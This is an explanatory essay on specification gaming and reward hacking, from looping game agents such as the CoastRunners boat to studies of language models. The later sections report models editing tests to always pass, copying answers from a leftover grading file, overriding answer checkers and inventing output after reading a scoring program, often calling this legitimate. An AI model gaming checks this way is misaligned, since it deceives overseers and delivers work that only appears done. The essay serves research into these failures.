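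These changes helped the agent pursue distant rewards, but a higher discount factor also makes an endless loop more valuable. Pohlen and colleagues proved that in a game without randomness, compressing the values leaves the best policy unchanged, so if that policy is a loop, it remains the best.

### Learning from human judgments

Christiano and colleagues' preference method trains the agent on a learned model of people's judgments instead of the game's score. If the judges in a racing game preferred boats that followed the course, the agent would have less reason to circle a lagoon.

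But the agent still maximises a proxy, which is now a prediction of what people will prefer after watching a second or two of play. People can misjudge a clip, as the judges in Pong did, and the model can mispredict their judgment, as the frozen reward models did.

Repetition is especially hard to detect in short clips, because a loop is visible only over time. A clip of a boat hitting a target looks like good play unless the judge recognises the lagoon or knows that the boat has already hit the same target forty times. Longer clips would show the loop but would take judges much more time to watch. Ibarz and colleagues used up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips, which is about six and a half hours of footage. With one-minute clips, the same number of comparisons would come to about 227 hours.

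An agent can also learn to look successful without doing the task. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment from the 2017 preference work in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The judges saw the scene from only one angle, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. The researchers fixed that particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but, as with bugs in a game, someone had to notice the trick first.

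### What became of OpenAI's proposals

In its 2016 post about CoastRunners, OpenAI suggested three ways to avoid such failures: learning from demonstrations, learning from human feedback, and using experience of many similar games to infer what the player is supposed to do.

OpenAI expected an agent that imitated people to try to finish the race, because nearly all people do. This is plausible for pure imitation, but pure imitation did badly in Atari games, and agents that also trained on the score had the same incentives as before. Demonstrations are still widely used in 2026, and Mhammedi and Cohan give robotics as an example. They add that an agent meant to surpass people has to do more than imitate them. Their own agents learned from routes found by a search program. Because such a search ranks routes by score, its demonstrations can contain the exploits that human recordings were supposed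 to avoid.

Human feedback has probably been the most influential remedy, though mainly outside games. Mhammedi and Cohan mention preference labels as a standard part of aligning language models, whereas Atari researchers still mostly train on the score. OpenAI thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but nobody seems to have tried this in CoastRunners. It also suggested that a person could share control with the agent. In Road Runner, that person might block each deliberate death, but would have to watch the agent closely during training.

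The proposal to learn from similar games seems to have had the least effect on this problem. An agent trained on many racing games might infer that the goal is to finish the race, even if one game's score rewarded something else. But researchers wrote the fixes for loops in StarCraft II, Pokémon Red and Montezuma's Revenge by hand. OpenAI also warned that such an inference could be wrong. An agent might learn from many games that driving off the road carries a small penalty, then do so in a game where it matters much more.

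Which remedy to try first depends mainly on what causes the repetition:

| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Items or shields come back and pay again | Pay once for each, or pay for progress instead | Someone has to define progress, and the agent may need to remember what it has collected |
| An added reward counts gains but not losses | Potential-based shaping | It can't correct a fault in the game's own score |
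| A reward for novelty pays for moving scenery | Raise the threshold, or reward new positions | Small but real discoveries may no longer count |
| Dying lets the agent earn the same points again | End the training episode at each death | The agent doesn't learn to use its remaining lives |
| The game has a bug | Patch it, or treat its use as a failure | Someone has to find the bug first, and a patched game may no longer be comparable |
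| The agent can't yet play the next part | Train with recordings of human play | The agent may still return to the loop if it pays more |
| No available score matches what people want | Train on human judgments of clips long enough to show a loop | Judging takes many hours, and people can be fooled |

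## What the cases can be used to show about specifying goals

People draw different lessons from the boat in CoastRunners. Some think OpenAI gave it the wrong objective, others might call it a poor learner, and a researcher who only wanted to compare algorithms could reasonably say it did its job. Whether to change the reward, improve the agent or leave both alone depends on the diagnosis. The diagnosis varies from case to case, and more than one can apply to the same case.

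### The objective was wrong

In a 2016 post, OpenAI argued that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what an agent should do, so researchers end up using imperfect measures that are easy to take. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind made a similar argument in 2020 and predicted that researchers would have to specify tasks more accurately as their algorithms improve. If a reward is slightly wrong, a mediocre algorithm may still behave roughly as intended because it never finds the strange solution that scores higher, but a very good algorithm might find it.

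NetHack is the strongest evidence that proxies are hard to avoid, since an agent that never wins learns nothing from a reward for winning. Dharna and colleagues treat the camping there as an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. CoastRunners is a less clear case, because a reward for distance along the course would have been much closer to the real aim, although software that worked from the screen might have had trouble measuring it.

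One objection is that the designers of these rewards were careless. The StarCraft II team rewarded damage to shields that grow back, which looks like an obvious mistake in hindsight. Dharna and colleagues reply that most experienced researchers expect reward functions to have loopholes, and that a new one shouldn't be trusted even after extensive testing. The Pokémon Red experiments give this some support, because their designers anticipated a loop from gaining levels but missed the one from healing. But a collection of surprising failures can't show how often careful designers get a reward right.

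Another objection is that the treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge and the blinking pyramid in Q*bert are just bugs in old cartridges. Krakovna and colleagues answer that the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction rather than the bug itself. In their example, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designers had made a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics, probably without noticing. Krakovna and colleagues argue that this could happen in the real world too. Someone who builds a system to manage traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a clever enough agent could find one.

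Dharna and colleagues retell an older experiment that used a physical circuit instead of a simulator. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to configure a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs to keep time. The search found a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but it was actually a radio receiver. It was amplifying signals from nearby computers, and these signals happened to be stable over the two milliseconds in which the researchers sampled the output.

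Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. This answers the objection about bugs well, but it stretches the idea of a wrong objective. Nearly any unwanted behaviour that earns a high reward becomes a specification failure, so the claim that the objective was wrong is hard to disprove. The definition also hides a practical difference, because fixing the blinking pyramid requires a patch to the game, whereas fixing the shield exploit requires a different reward.

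### The learner was too weak

Saunders and colleagues wrote that a human gamer would never get stuck replaying Level 1 of Road Runner. If they are right, the score may be a good objective for that game, and the agent just needs to get better at Level 2.

The best evidence for this view comes from Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft them into tools. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to imitate people in online videos, then rewarded it for obtaining items. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch the agent found. If it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared without any crafting. The software counted this as a success, but the item didn't work. The agent couldn't make a pickaxe with a fake crafting table, so it never reached the more valuable rewards.

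Another version of the agent, which had learned from only the first few minutes of human games, did not use the glitch. It was probably better at basic crafting. Dharna and colleagues think that an agent able to reach the later rewards often enough will abandon the glitch even if it finds it again, because making a fake item forfeits more reward than it earns. The reward function was faulty in both versions, but only the agent that couldn't craft properly kept exploiting it. More training on the same rewards didn't stop it, and the researchers avoided the problem by starting from better examples.

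A stronger learner should similarly leave loops that are only local optima, such as those in Road Runner, NetHack and Alien. It would probably earn more reward from loops that are global optima, by circling the lagoon in CoastRunners more efficiently or keeping the enemy's shields recharging for longer.

More skilled agents can also find new exploits, such as the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack. Anyone who blames a loop on a weak learner can therefore test that explanation by training a better one and checking whether it progresses.

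### Nothing went wrong

A loophole may not matter to someone who is only comparing learning algorithms, and the kind of search that finds loopholes also finds good ideas. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, on the fifth line, although players learn to use only the third or fourth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Nobody calls this specification gaming, because winning was all anyone wanted from the program. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 at one end of a spectrum and the flipped Lego block at the other, and say they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

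Human players also farm points, and they knew about the loops in Q*bert and in the treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge before any program found them. It would be odd to call a program's point farming a failure if we consider the same play skillful when a person does it.

Unlike the agent, a person who farms gems knows that it is a trick. They have played other games, perhaps read the manual, and can recognise a finish line. OpenAI described the goal of CoastRunners as the one "understood by most humans", but the agent's reward did not convey that understanding. Dharna and colleagues add that people can keep several goals in mind and rank them, whereas the agent was only maximising its score. A person can also stop farming points if a friend wants to race. Their high score is decent evidence that they can play the rest of the game, but the agent's score is no evidence that it could finish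 the course.

Whether looping is a problem therefore depends on what the score is used for. Two algorithms competing for points can be compared fairly even if both loop. But the CoastRunners score was misleading for OpenAI, which had relied on it to measure racing. A high reward also doesn't show success when researchers wrote the reward themselves as a means to something else. In Pokémon, for example, they didn't want a team that heals 399 times per game.

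### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In all these cases the unwanted behaviour earned reward. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and the standard example is CoinRun.

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by reaching a coin at the far right. Researchers trained agents on these levels, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random but reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the far right. The reward was correct throughout, but during training an agent that always went right earned as much as one that looked for the coin.

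The remedy is more varied training. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels, this kind of failure became about a third as common. A better reward wouldn't have helped, because the agent already earned reward for exactly what the researchers wanted.

A second experiment by the same group looks more like repetition. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test reversed this ratio, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

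The boat in CoastRunners was earning a lot of reward, while the agent chasing its own inventory was earning none, so they had different problems even though they might look the same on video. More varied courses would have helped the boat only if some of them had no high-scoring loop.

### Loops in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, rewarding correct answers, working code or responses that people like. Researchers in this area usually use the term *reward hacking* for exploiting a faulty reward.

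The closest parallel to CoastRunners is a small grid game called Boat Race. The player moves around a circuit and earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but can also earn it by repeatedly stepping off an arrow and back onto it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the game into text. They gave models the map and the available moves without explaining the aim, and recorded both the visible reward and a hidden score for going around the track.

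| Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters), after training on the visible reward | about 22 | about 0 |

GPT-5-mini sometimes got stuck stepping between two squares. In one game it wrote that it had been going back and forth, but carried on anyway. Qwen2.5 models of all four sizes tested, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, also ended up stepping back and forth after training. They had scored very badly before training, so training produced the loop. The training method compared four attempts at a time and made the moves in the better ones more likely.

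Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration, since the models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap. That may be only part of the explanation, because the loop earned about 22 and the model that completed laps earned about 24, so even a model that had tried a lap would have gained little by switching. Boat Race is milder than CoastRunners in this respect, since looping in CoastRunners reportedly earned more than any normal race.

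A loop can also form inside a single answer. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models on maths problems using a process reward model, a network that scores every step of a solution. The usual approach adds these scores up, like points in a game:

value of an answer = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Suppose a step that only plans the solution scores 0.8 and a calculation with a mistake scores −0.9 (both numbers are invented). Three planning steps earn 2.4, and ten earn 8. Three planning steps followed by a failed calculation earn 1.5. A model that isn't good at the calculation scores highest if it keeps planning and never tries to solve the problem.

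That is roughly what happened. The models learned to think about the problem without solving it, and training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five maths tests had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Cheng and colleagues then valued each answer by its worst step alone:

value of an answer = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

With this change, ten planning steps were worth no more than one, and the same model reached an average of 49.3. It still found an exploit at about step 270, when it began giving irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The reward model rated these highly because it scored each step with no indication that it was the last. Checking final answers for a tenth of the problems reduced the exploitation and raised the average to 53.3.

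In another run, the model started writing long, repetitive answers that the answer checker still marked correct, and training collapsed within five steps. The researchers tried withholding the reward from repetitive answers, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their detector missed.

Reward models that score a whole answer leave less room for loops, but language models can exploit them in much the same way as the Atari agents exploited frozen reward models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for counselling and creative writing. The reward kept rising, but results on outside tests eventually declined. To counter this, they had another language model read samples during training and write penalties for bad habits the reward seemed to encourage. This allowed longer training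 and improved results on the outside tests.

### How often language models exploit a reward

Most studies of language models look at shortcuts rather than loops. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which a model could score well through unintended behaviour. In one, the model has to summarise articles, but one of the files is empty and the scoring program checks little more than the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and invented a summary for the empty file.

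They also compared four models before and after reinforcement training for reasoning. All four exploited the tasks more often after this training, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because much of the training had involved code. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

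*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs with software tools. One job was to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight tool calls if done properly. OpenAI's o3 found a leftover grading file and copied the answers from it in two calls. The models' exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6 percent. The two models' later training differed in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to reinforcement learning.

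Thaman also found that models that almost never exploited the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. This resembles Road Runner, where the agent had a reason to die on purpose because it was bad at the next level. Closing off the shortcuts cut exploitation by almost 90 percent without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely with the test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found it in 0.7 percent of o3's runs across one large set of tasks. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), warns against pooling such figures or using them to conclude that larger models exploit more. Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these studies.

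Some researchers have had trouble producing reward hacking at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit, and hints in the problem descriptions that could help a model find them. Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look. The team then trained several models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25 percent and Qwen fewer than 5 percent. A loophole in the reward is evidently not enough to produce reward hacking, and models differ in how readily they exploit one.

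### Why some exploits take over during training

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward hacking is partly a matter of training dynamics, meaning which behaviour the training signal strengthens first and how fast. The company trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one particular word. It repeated this with six words:

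| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Training steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

If each training step used 128 stories, "midnight" would at first appear in about two of them, and "Tuesday" in about one story every five steps. The model can't learn to use a word more often if it has never used it, just as an untrained agent can't learn from a key it has never reached in Montezuma's Revenge. Once the word appears and earns a reward, the model uses it more often and so earns the reward more often. "Tuesday" was in 47.7 percent of stories by step 100 and still rising.

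The difficulty of the real task also affected how quickly the model learned to earn the hidden reward. In a second set of experiments, the model had to follow several writing rules, and the hidden reward was for using the word "silver". When it had to meet every rule to earn any visible reward, half its responses contained "silver" by step 38. This took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, and 77 when the visible reward was an average over seven rules. If all the responses fail at the real task, or all succeed, only "silver" makes some score higher than others.

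These figures come from a very small model, with one result per condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Prime Intellect also planted the faulty reward in every experiment, so the dynamics explain when a model starts to exploit a bad reward, but not why the reward is bad.

The timing of exploitation may still be useful. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method that learns from a few training runs to predict when exploitation will take over in a new one. When the researchers used its predictions to choose safer training problems, exploitation started later in follow-up runs and the models did better at the real tasks.

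### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Most coding tasks reward the model only once, at the end, so an exploit usually gets that single reward without doing the work, rather than collecting rewards repeatedly. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models could edit the tests that judged their code. Their first attempts to rewrite the tests failed, but they later replaced them with print statements that always passed, and this strategy came to dominate training in all five repetitions with each model. By contrast, the boat in CoastRunners hit real targets under the game's own rules and could not edit the scoreboard.

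Language models also know far more about what people want. The boat could learn about racing only from its own experience of the game, whereas a model that edits a test has read a great deal about what tests are for. In Thaman's study, 72 percent of the exploiting runs included an explicit written justification, and the models often described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Many of these cases are therefore poorly explained by a lack of the knowledge that separates a human player from an Atari agent.

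That knowledge does make it possible to give the model useful instructions. Telling a model to complete laps helped in Boat Race, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to use a particular exploit reduced it substantially, though not to zero. But instructions during training can backfire. When Prime Intellect told its small model not to write about metals, the model started using "silver" at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction, possibly because mentioning metals made the model more likely to write about them.

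A third difference is that a language model that learns to exploit one task can go on to exploit others. The network that steered the boat presumably did nothing else, so its exploit was confined to CoastRunners. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned to cheat at a number puzzle by overriding the program that checked their answers. On a separate set of programming problems, they then wrote code that just returned the answers to the visible tests. One model, Qwen3-8B, did this 3 percent of the time before the reinforcement stage and 17 percent after it. Since the trick was different, the models had apparently picked up a general tendency to exploit checks.

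Something similar happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the model's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its goblin mentions. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality, where the reward didn't apply. Some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, then became training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, so it had to add an instruction to its coding tool to keep goblins out of the answers.
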